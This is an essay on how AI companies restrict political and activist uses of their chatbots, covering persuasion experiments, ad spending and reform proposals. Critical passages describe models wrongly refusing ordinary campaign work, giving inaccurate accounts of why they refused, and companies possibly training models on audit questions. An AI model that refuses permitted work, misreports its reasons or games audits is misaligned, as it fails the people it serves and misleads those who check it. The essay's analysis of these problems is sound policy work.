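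A government can't ask an AI company to delete a draft it doesn't know about, but it can press the company to change how its model handles a whole subject, as India's government did indirectly after Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi. This pressure is harder to trace than a removal request because there may be no specific post to identify and no count of requests to publish.

Companies also pay more attention to some countries than to others. Le Pochat and colleagues found that Facebook missed 0.85% of ads from political pages in the United States, but 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. They could not isolate the cause, because a current election or a few prominent advertisers might also have affected the rates. Le Pochat told GPB, a US public broadcaster, that Facebook wasn't paying much attention to protecting communities outside the United States.

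Like social media companies, AI providers seem to pay more attention to some countries than others, judging by Anthropic's more frequent tests during the 2024 US election. More abuse, including abuse by governments, therefore probably goes unnoticed in neglected countries. It is less clear that honest activists there will be wrongly restricted more often, because the researchers measured Facebook's 55% rate of mistaken takedowns only in the United States.

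### A deleted post and a refused request

Because social media posts are public, researchers can check later which ones have disappeared. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) checked whether each tweet and account in its Twitter sample was still available five months later. Outside researchers can't count chatbot refusals this way, because when a chatbot refuses to write a strike notice, for example, only the user and the provider can know about it.

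Social media isn't fully transparent either. Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022), in *(In)visible moderation*, noted that the processes behind removals are largely invisible, which makes bias hard to assess. At the time of BSR's review, Meta notified users when it made their accounts harder to find in searches, but not when it ranked their posts lower in other people's feeds. Lowering posts without notice resembles a chatbot's deflection, because in both cases the activist gets less than they wanted and isn't told.

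Experiments, however, are much easier with AI. A researcher can send a model thousands of requests that differ only in the political cause, without publishing anything. A similar test on Facebook requires placing real ads. Matias and colleagues, whose work Le Pochat and colleagues discuss, submitted 238 ads and found that Facebook had wrongly prohibited ten. Comparing 20 causes with any precision would take thousands of ads, which would be expensive and might mislead the people who saw them. Outsiders can therefore measure a model's bias quite well under test conditions, but they know little about what happens to real activists.

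AI restrictions also affect a campaign at an earlier stage than social media moderation does. An organiser whose leaflet is deleted from Facebook still has the text and can print it, but if a model refuses to write the leaflet, the organiser has to write it without the model's help. A refusal can also affect work that nobody meant to publish and that social media moderation rarely affects, such as translating the minutes of a meeting or planning who will speak at a rally.

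But refusals are usually easier to get around than deletions. An activist who leaves Instagram loses their audience there. The Palestinian journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, who had nearly a million followers, told Human Rights Watch that he had lost access to his account five times in about six weeks. A chatbot user has no followers to lose and can take the same request to another provider in a minute, and some models refuse far less often than others. Switching is harder for people in countries that providers don't support, and for groups that have built their own tools on one company's model.

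Repeated attempts may carry a risk, though. When Meta wrongly removed posts in 2021, it added strikes to the users' accounts, which made their other posts harder to find. The strikes stayed unless the user appealed successfully. OpenAI also tracks each account's violations, but it is unclear whether requests that a filter blocks by mistake count. If they do, a campaigner who rewords a harmless request five times could have a worse record than one who gives up after the first.

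## What do the restrictions prevent, and what do they cost movements?

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI model changed people's political views more than one with an elite debater, and it made people much more likely to sign a real petition. So AI companies have good reason to be careful about political persuasion. But the researchers paid people to take part, while a campaign has to find voters who will talk without being paid. The evidence of danger is also mostly about persuasive chatbots and covert operations, while OpenAI's ban also covers a volunteer group's text messages.

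### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults to agree with set positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people who had talked to the most advanced models agreed with the position roughly 9 to 12 points more than a control group did, on a 100-point scale. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o had a smaller effect, about 7 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed about 40% of the original change.

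Giving the models information about the person they were talking to made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to pack its replies with facts, increased persuasiveness much more but also made the models less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and they moved 2 to 3 points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale. Political advertising usually has a smaller effect. Opinions shifted more in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the change reached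 double digits.

Many voters probably had weaker opinions about psychedelics than about Trump. If that explains the difference, AI persuasion matters most for ballot measures and unfamiliar causes. It could greatly help a new movement or its opponents.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners' views by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. AI models moved them by about 13. The models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they could supply, since their replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models were no more persuasive than debaters with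 extra coaching.

AI also affected what people did. In the last of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports separate experiments with 14,779 British adults, which used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to an AI model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

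Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. This is probably the result that matters most to organisers, because a movement usually has many more sympathisers than active members.

### Voters can ignore a chatbot

As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They had agreed to listen, whereas a voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign can delete it. People may also distrust the company behind the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic questions when people thought it was biased.

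Chen and colleagues, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), treat persuasion as two steps, in which voters must first receive a message and then accept it. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Saving roughly a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but persuasion would still be expensive.

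Suppose a petition campaign texts 100,000 people a link to its chatbot, and 2% of them have a full conversation. If the chatbot raises the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, as in the better of the two petition experiments, the campaign gains 394 signatures, or about one for every 250 texts. Getting 3% of people to talk instead of 2% would add 197 signatures, while using the most persuasive strategy in that experiment, which beat the average by only four points, would add 80.

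The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked to an AI model five to ten months earlier, its effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A chatbot would therefore be most useful to a campaign in the last days before a vote.

All of these experiments took place in online surveys, and none measured how people voted. A field study would offer the chatbot to a random half of a voter list and then compare turnout between the two halves, since turnout is a public record in many places. Campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so such a study should be feasible.

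### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent more on AI ads without waiting for better evidence. By early September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 164 ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October, the count had risen to 220 ads and spending to $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 spent in the whole 2024 cycle (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The latest total, reported after the election, was $187 million (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

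These sums are what advertisers spent on showing the ads, not on AI. Spending on all ads had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI ads made up less than 3% of the total, although the researchers believe they missed many. They relied on news reports, disclaimers and watching the ads themselves, so they could easily overlook an ad whose script came from a chatbot.

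Republican candidates and groups paid for about 80% of the ads in the September count, and Deck put their share at 90% after the election. These figures don't show that AI companies' rules favour Republicans, because the counts don't identify which tools made the ads, and more Republicans than Democrats in a survey of political consultants reported using AI every day. It is also unclear whether the ads worked. Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, noted that nobody yet knew whether they would bring out voters.

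### The case for restricting political use

The midterms support OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt. Spending on AI ads grew more than 3,000-fold in one election cycle, and disclosure laws did not keep up. Only 30 states require some kind of disclaimer on political ads that use AI, there is no federal requirement, and just 27% of the ads in the October count had one. Models can also become more persuasive quickly. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points and one from August 2024 by 8.6, although the two were about the same size. A company that waited for proof that AI had swung an election would be acting after the result, which is much harder to reverse than a ban.

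AI also removes the limit that human working time puts on persuasion. One canvasser would need more than a year of full-time work to hold 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. A chatbot can hold them all in an evening, and the experiments suggest that it would be more persuasive than the canvasser in each one. Even if most of the effect faded within months, a small shift in the final week of a campaign could decide a close race.

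Voters also can't be relied on to spot bad arguments. In the comparison with debaters, conversations were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. A campaign that cares only about winning therefore has little reason to slow its chatbot down with careful fact-checking. Vargiu and Nai report that the most persuasive set-up in the 2025 experiments shifted opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, but was less accurate.

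Covert influence operations are the most serious worry. In the April 2026 tests described above, two models completed more than half the tasks in an automated influence operation after Anthropic removed their safeguards. The company added that even these two would need substantial human direction.

A government that now pays many people to run fake accounts could perhaps replace most of them with AI models and keep a few supervisors. The tests measured only whether the models finished tasks, so they don't show whether people would have believed the results, and a fake account still has to find an audience. But newer models can probably do more than those tested in April, and a government can keep trying for a long time.

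### How much would a ban on deception cover?

A ban on deception would completely cover the operations in Anthropic's tests, because they depend on fake personas and fabricated content. It would also cover the AI ads that voters dislike most. In a survey that Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. But 84% also objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. Nobody would be deceived if the candidate approved the words and the ad disclosed the technique, so some voters may want more than a ban on deception.

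False claims by honest campaigners are harder to deal with. A housing charity might, for example, set up a chatbot without noticing that one in ten of the chatbot's claims is wrong, and so misinform voters without meaning to. Anthropic's ban on false information about policies could cover this case, but a rule against only deliberate deception could not.

A rule on accuracy can also burden some movements more than others. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, across countries and models, even though the researchers had told both to stay factual. A conservative campaign using the same model and instructions as its opponent could therefore break the rule more often, or have to spend more time checking claims.

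A ban on deception wouldn't prevent honest persuasion on a huge scale. If a party openly offers an accurate, clearly labelled chatbot and a million voters talk to it, the party has deceived none of them. The label might not change the outcome much either, since an earlier study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Some people would welcome better-informed voters, but others would worry that influence was going to whoever had the best chatbot. OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots addresses that worry, and Anthropic's current rules mostly don't.

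The evidence for this concern comes from conversations, though. The AI models beat the debaters by making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a text message about a rent cap has room for one or two. OpenAI's rule treats the tenants' texts the same as a national party's chatbot, although only the chatbot has the advantage the experiments measured.

### What movements lose

The evidence on how consultants use AI is better than the evidence on how activists use it. Most consultants in the survey described above use it every day. Unions and charities also write scripts and fundraising emails, but data on how many hours AI saves them is hard to find. The survey of consultants is a poor substitute, because consultants can already write a competent press release without help.

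The experiments give some idea of the donations and signatures a movement could gain by using a chatbot. Under OpenAI's rules, a charity could probably use a chatbot to raise money for children's meals, but not to collect signatures for a petition asking Parliament to fund the meals.

The models themselves are not much of an obstacle. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among those that argued as the researchers told them to. The usage policy is the main obstacle for a movement that wants a chatbot like this from OpenAI, but enforcement is uneven, so a rival who ignores the policy may well face no penalty.

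A group that can't use AI to tailor its written messages may lose little by writing one good message by hand and sending it to everyone. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages an AI model had tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the gain in the larger experiments was only 0.4 points. However, these studies tailored messages to people's views and backgrounds. The tenants' volunteers know which resident's rent went up by a fifth, and mentioning that might work better than tailoring a message to the resident's age.

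### A thousand messages, with and without AI

Suppose two groups each want to send 1,000 tailored messages about a vote four weeks away. One has ten employees, paid $30 an hour, who can each spare ten hours. The other has only five volunteers, who each give two hours a week. A message takes six minutes to write by hand. With AI, a group spends three hours and 20 minutes preparing its notes and instructions, then one minute checking each message. The subscription costs $20.

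| | Ten paid staff | No paid staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time available before the vote | 100 hours | 40 hours |
| Messages written by hand in that time | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost by hand | $3,000 in wages | Nothing |
| Time for 1,000 messages with AI | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost of 1,000 messages with AI | $620 | $20 |
| Messages if the group spends all its time using AI | 5,800 | 2,200 |

If a provider bans this use of AI, the staffed group pays an extra $2,380 and still sends all its messages. The volunteers send 600 fewer messages. To send those too, they would need another 60 hours of work, or $1,800 to hire someone at the same wage.

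In the last row, where both groups use AI for as long as they can, the staffed group sends about 2.6 times as many messages as the volunteers, compared with 2.5 times as many by hand. As long as people check every message, AI multiplies the number each group can send by nearly the same amount. It closes the gap only if both groups stop at 1,000 messages.

### Do equal bans favour groups with staff and money?

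Some people argue that banning political uses of AI hurts poor groups more than rich ones, even though the rule applies equally to both. Political work needs labour, which a group can get from employees, volunteers or AI. When a provider bans the use of its AI for this work, a rich group can use its employees or hire more, but a poor one has only its volunteers.

This staffing argument works when a lack of time to write holds the poorer group back and both sides want to reach about the same number of people. For example, if a tenants' association and a landlord are writing to the same 1,000 households, the landlord gains nothing from being able to write 5,800 messages. The argument is much weaker if one generic message would work nearly as well, since the volunteers can write that in an evening.

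The comparison with debaters offers some support. Without AI, a group that could hire elite debaters would move people by 3.6 points more per conversation than one that relied on ordinary volunteers. If both groups used the same AI model, that difference would disappear. The richer group would struggle to regain it by buying a better model, because ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points in the 2025 experiments. A small open-weight model with special training was as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

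For the special training, the researchers used about 56,000 conversations to teach a second model to pick the most persuasive replies. At nine minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, paying participants would cost roughly £100,000. A national party could afford that, but a tenants' association could not. However, the method made the most advanced models only about 0.6 points more persuasive, so it would give the party only a small advantage.

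The opposing argument is that open access to AI increases rich groups' lead. If everyone can produce good material for almost nothing, success depends more on how many people see it. AI doesn't make contact lists, voter data or advertising cheaper, and a rich group can use the money it saves on writing to buy more of them and reach more people.

Suppose both groups in the example stop checking every message, and each text costs two cents to write and send. The staffed group spends the $2,400 it saves in wages on 120,000 texts. The volunteers have $100, which pays for 5,000. The staffed group would then send 24 times as many texts as the volunteers, up from 2.5 times as many.

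This spending argument holds when there are many more people to reach, a group can pay to reach strangers, and extra messages still have some effect. It fails in a small town where every voter has already heard from both sides. The midterm figures fit it fairly well. Advertisers spent an average of about $490,000 on each ad in the September count, so even if AI made the ads cheap to produce, showing them was expensive. Issue groups, independents and other advertisers outside the two party camps could make AI ads but couldn't buy the same audience. They paid for about 9% of the ads but accounted for only 3% of the spending, or roughly a third of the average per ad.

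Even so, a ban on AI-written messages is a poor way to limit the power of money. Without AI, the staffed group could have an employee write one generic text in an hour and spend the rest of its $3,000 sending it to nearly 150,000 people. If tailoring adds as little as the experiments suggest, the group's lead in reach is about the same with or without the ban. The volunteers would still lose time because of the ban, but it might not change many votes either way.

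Conversations are different because nobody can write one and send it to everyone. At 14 minutes each, the staffed group has time for about 430 conversations without chatbots, and the volunteers have time for about 170. With chatbots, the limit is how many people reply. If 2% of each group's contacts reply, the staffed group gets 2,400 conversations from its 120,000 contacts and the volunteers get 100 from their 5,000. That lead of 24 to one strongly supports the spending argument. But if the volunteers' contacts are members and neighbours who know the group, and 20% of them reply, the volunteers get 1,000 conversations, about six times as many as they could hold themselves. The staffed group's lead is then 2.4 to one, about the same as without chatbots.

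These response rates are invented, but they illustrate what to measure. A ban on campaign chatbots probably protects small groups from rich opponents who can pay to contact millions of strangers. It probably hurts movements with many loyal members and little money, such as a large tenants' union, because those movements are the most likely to get replies.

Both arguments also assume that the model helps each side equally. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has the same access. In their experiments, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points and AI by about 13. If a model argued for the landlords but refused to argue for the tenants, the tenants' volunteers would move opinions by about eight points less per conversation than the landlords' model. That gap is larger than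 what the tenants would gain by replacing their volunteers with world-class debaters.

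## What would make access more even?

Most proposed reforms are meant either to measure how unevenly providers apply their rules or to help people whom a model has wrongly refused. They would do little for small groups hurt by a rule that the provider applies perfectly, because those groups need a different rule or an exception.

### Publishing figures on mistakes

Several of the proposals come from the Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups and academics drew up for social media companies in 2018 and expanded in 2021. Under the original version, companies should publish how many posts and accounts they remove, tell each affected user which rule they broke, and offer an appeal to a person who had no part in the first decision. The 2021 version adds that moderators should understand the language and politics of the content they review. The principles aren't binding, though Apple,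 Google and Facebook endorsed them.

An AI provider could publish counts of refusals, filter blocks and account closures by country, language and topic, which would help outsiders find where it applies its rules unevenly. Anthropic already sorts conversations finely enough to do some of this. In October it found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. After the midterms it reported that people were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures than on better-known contests. Anthropic could probably also count how often Claude refused these requests. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, has a chapter on democracy where such figures would fit.

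Published refusal rates alone could mislead, though. Suppose a model refuses 8% of political requests in English and 12% in Somali. Speakers of each language then review a sample of the refusals and judge that 20% of the English ones and 60% of the Somali ones were mistakes. By their judgment, the model wrongly refused 1.6% of the English requests and 7.2% of the Somali ones. The rate of wrongful refusal is therefore 4.5 times as high in Somali as in English, while the published refusal rate is only 1.5 times as high.

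Companies have reason to hesitate before publishing a table of refusals by political cause, because every side could use it to accuse them of bias. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that they already face accusations from the right of bias against conservatives. Publishing small numbers could also endanger people. If a provider reported nine requests for protest flyers from Turkmenistan last month, the police there could try to find out who made them. Merging small countries into regional totals would reduce that risk. The provider would also have to count deflections. Otherwise, it could improve its figures by training the model to dodge requests it used to refuse.

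### Reasons and appeals

The Oversight Board wants providers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and to name the country and the restriction. Meta adopted similar advice in 2024 and now tells users when it removes a post because of a government request. A campaigner who knows what affected a reply can decide whether to reword the request, appeal or go to another company.

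This is harder with a chatbot because, as the Board warns, a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, however confident it sounds. In the Board's tests, one refusal from Claude Sonnet 4 cited a rule against flyers targeting any political figure, "regardless of country", yet the model wrote all five of the flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers against Xi Jinping on the ground that it did not produce protest flyers, but it wrote five against Trump.

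Notices should therefore come from the company's records where possible. A safeguard filter can log which category of content triggered a block. A refusal from training leaves no such record, so the company can accurately report only that the model declined and that the user may not have broken any rule. Anthropic's usage policy already includes a similar sentence about blocks, and showing it beside each block would take almost no work.

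Detailed reasons can help people evade the rules. If an operator learns that a filter caught 300 fake letters because they shared a phrase, the operator can leave it out of the next 300. The Future of Free Speech (2025), which favours more openness, accepts that describing how a company trained its model to block harmful content may help people get round the training. But a provider can tell users which rule they broke without revealing how it detected them. For example, telling a user that the policy prohibits campaign emails reveals only what the policy already says. The Santa Clara Principles also allow companies not to notify users in cases such as spam and phishing, as long as their rules set out these exceptions.

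AI companies could have a person review every appeal against an account closure, though refusals are too numerous for this to be practical. At ten minutes each, the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours, or about 70 full-time reviewers, which a company of its size can afford. For a campaign, a deadline for the decision may matter even more than a human reviewer. A provider could promise to decide appeals from political groups within two days during the month before a vote, but spammers would soon claim to be political groups.

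### Repeated audits by outsiders

Outside audits cover only parts of the problem. The Oversight Board varied which government users wanted to criticise, but it sent every request from an Australian address and did not test whether the user's language or location affected the responses. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, also scored companies on 27 questions about their policies and practices in its 2025 report. OpenAI and Anthropic each got five out of six points for transparency towards users, but for their terms and policies OpenAI got only four out of 16 and Anthropic seven. By that measure, both companies explain their decisions better than they write their rules, although the think tank looked mainly at rules on hate speech and disinformation, not campaigning.

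A fuller audit would be affordable. Suppose auditors compare 20 pairs of causes in ten languages on six models, using 310 matched pairs of requests for each comparison. One round would take 744,000 requests and cost about $15,000 at two cents each. Checking the translations would take 1,860 hours at a minute per request, and cost about $56,000 at $30 an hour. Chance alone could produce about 60 false alarms among the round's 1,200 comparisons, so the auditors would also have to budget for retests. They would need new rounds, too, when the models changed.

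Companies can undermine an audit by training their models on its questions, so auditors should keep some questions unpublished and replace them each round. Auditors also need permission. To see what a user in Minsk sees, a researcher would have to get round Anthropic's sign-up checks or other restrictions, which Anthropic prohibits without authorisation.

If auditors find a gap, companies can probably act on it. The Future of Free Speech argues that training data are unlikely to differ much between the models it tested, so companies' design choices must play a decisive role in what the models will write. The claim about training data is a guess, since nobody outside the companies has seen the data. But after Grok did poorly on SpeechMap, xAI raised its scores by rewriting a system prompt.

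### Anthropic's outside review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a free-expression review involving The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project. By early December, neither Anthropic nor these groups appeared to have published any results, so the review is not yet evidence that Claude is fair or unfair to any movement.

*AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, objected that left-leaning donors had given significant sums to the reviewers. Anthropic replied that the affiliations and funding of the experts it works with span the political spectrum. The Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, said that no single funder provides more than a tenth of its revenue. The Future of Free Speech pointed to its 2024 report, which it said had found chatbots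 more likely to refuse requests for right-of-centre content. A group trying to hide bias against the right would be unlikely to publish that finding.

According to Lucas's article, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation have both funded the Collective Intelligence Project and bought shares in Anthropic. A funder with a financial interest in the company under review has a more direct conflict of interest than one with political views, though this doesn't show that either funder would interfere. If the reviewers publish their prompts, the answers and the grading rules, any critic can rerun the tests without having to trust the funders.

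### Verified access for civil-society groups

Anthropic lets some users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, because filters can flag their legitimate work as dangerous. Some activists have the same problem. War crimes archives handle descriptions of executions, and abortion-pill helplines discuss prescription drugs. A similar programme for civil-society groups would reduce wrongful blocks. It would also give governments' critics terms closer to the tailored ones Anthropic can already offer governments. OpenAI could go further and allow verified small groups a fixed number of campaign messages, which would ease the unequal effects of its ban.

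The drawback is that somebody has to decide who counts as civil society. A provider that asks for a registration certificate would exclude most independent groups in Belarus, where the authorities have dissolved hundreds of organisations since 2021. It would also admit groups that governments set up to imitate independent ones. Large charities can complete the paperwork more easily than small volunteer groups.

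Verification could also expose dissidents. VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* lists the questions privacy advocates ask about identity checks: what data the company collects, how long it keeps the data, which vendor handles it, and what happens when a legal request arrives. Anthropic has caught users building surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents, and a file of verified activists would make them easier to identify.

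A trusted rights organisation could instead check the groups and give the provider only an anonymous code for each one. The organisation would then become a target for hackers, and it would decide which groups could be verified. The programme would also have to stay optional, because unregistered groups would be worse off than they are now if a provider demanded verification before helping with an ordinary leaflet.

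### Asking campaigners before the rules change

Consultation mainly addresses uneven wording. Campaigners could have told OpenAI that its rules don't make clear whether people may use its AI to translate a leaflet, or that a ban on lobbying seems to cover a parent writing to the council. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, recommend consulting people a company's decisions may affect.

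In 2025, Anthropic cited user feedback among its reasons for revising its policy. According to Rijo, it published the latest policy on October 8, five weeks before the rules took effect. That gave users time to adjust to the final text, but they would also have had a chance to change it if Anthropic had published a draft five weeks earlier.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company taking advice from outside experts when it identifies risks. Experts in misuse are likely to spot the misuse that a permission would allow. A company that doesn't also hear from campaigners, who know what work a ban would stop, will tend to write rules that are too strict. But consultations favour organisations with policy staff, and a tenants' association may never hear that one is under way. A provider could invite short examples of real tasks, in any language, and publish a ruling on each. Volunteers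 could then contribute without writing a ten-page submission.

### Does a ban on campaign emails meet human-rights standards?

The UN Guiding Principles say that companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, recommends that AI companies try to meet international standards even where national rules fall short. For speech, reformers usually turn to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. It allows a government to restrict expression only under these conditions:

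- **Legality:** people can find the rule and understand it well enough to follow it.
- **Legitimate aim:** the rule protects something on a short list, such as other people's rights or public order.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the rule works, no milder one would do the job, and the harm is not out of proportion to the benefit.

Suppose the tenants' association used ChatGPT to write 500 emails about its ballot measure. OpenAI's rules would prohibit the emails even if a volunteer checked each one and added a line disclosing the use of AI.

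OpenAI's ban does only moderately well on legality. Anyone can read it, and it explicitly mentions emails. But OpenAI sets no threshold for "scaled" messaging, and ChatGPT has both written and refused the same campaign email within a day. The ban's aim is easier to defend, since voters have a right to choose without being manipulated.

The hardest thing to show is that OpenAI's ban is necessary. These emails deceive nobody, and OpenAI bans deception separately. In the persuasion experiments, tailoring messages added very little, and AI's clearest advantage came in live conversation. OpenAI could instead require a label, cap the number of messages per account or ban only campaign chatbots. Its best reply is that it can't see whether a person checked each email, so everyone would claim they had. That is a good argument against exempting emails that a person has reviewed, but a weaker one against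 a cap, because OpenAI can count messages. A determined operator could spread messages over many accounts, but would have to hide that the accounts were connected.

This ban would probably fail the necessity test if a government imposed it. The case against a company is weaker. The Future of Free Speech, which judges usage policies by these standards, acknowledges that the standards don't legally bind companies and that it is uncertain how far they apply to private conversations with a chatbot. The tenants can also take the same request to Claude, whereas a law would apply whichever provider they used. That defence would no longer hold if the other big providers copied OpenAI's rule.

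### European law gives users few rights against a refusal

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to give reasons when they remove a user's material or close an account because of it. Most online platforms that show users' material to the public must also offer an appeal, and may not let software alone decide it. These rules fit an AI model's refusal badly, because the company has declined to produce something new rather than removed something the user supplied.

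The Act's duty to give reasons fits an account closure better. ChatGPT and Claude store conversations and files, so a group in Vienna could argue that OpenAI is hosting its material and must give reasons for closing its account. It is unclear whether a court would agree. The Act also requires very large search engines to assess risks to free expression and elections and to pay for independent audits. Applying those duties to ChatGPT's search feature might uncover uneven treatment, but it would not give individual users a way to appeal.

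The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions about them that rely on a high-risk AI system, such as the refusal of a loan. This right doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal to write a leaflet. The Act classes systems meant to influence people's votes as high-risk, except for tools that only help organise a campaign. It can therefore regulate a party's chatbot, but it doesn't give the party a right to have one. EU data-protection law may help more, because it lets people demand human review of some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Only individuals have that right, so a charity that lost its account would need to find a member who could claim it.

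A guidance note by the Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights body with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, proposes measures for governments and companies on generative AI and free expression. Such guidance gives users no rights they could enforce in court.

### American law protects the provider's choice

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how the government can regulate speech. It doesn't require a private company to help anyone speak, and it may stop the government from requiring one to. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) cites the case to argue that AI models' outputs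 are protected too.

Courts haven't settled that question. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points out that Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution they train Claude on, which makes Claude's answers look more like the result of editorial choices. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in her separate opinion in *Moody*, asked whether a human has made an expressive choice at all when a company leaves the judgement to a language model. A provider that can't explain why its model refused the tenants but helped the landlords would have trouble showing that it meant to express anything.

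Even a law requiring AI companies to report refusals by political topic could be challenged in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In the United States, these reforms therefore depend largely on companies agreeing to them.

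### When regulators have their own politics

Some free-speech advocates prefer that governments not control AI's political answers, because a government could use that power for its own benefit. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, describes China's rules as building censorship into AI. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who lead research there, also see threats in the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI and in some state laws. A movement that supports regulation may regret it after a change of government.

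Governments can also influence models without passing a law. In June 2026 Anthropic negotiated with the US government over the safeguards on its Fable 5 model, which returned on July 1 with stricter filters. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* criticizes the lack of a public record of what officials demanded. The new filters targeted cybersecurity, but the public would know just as little about a similar negotiation over protest flyers. The Oversight Board's proposal that companies disclose government requests would help, without requiring a regulator to decide what counts as a fair answer.

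A law could follow the same approach by setting deadlines for appeals and requiring audits, while letting the provider decide the content of answers. If a ministry lists the causes that auditors test, it can leave out the movements it likes least, so groups from opposing sides should be able to add their own causes to the list.
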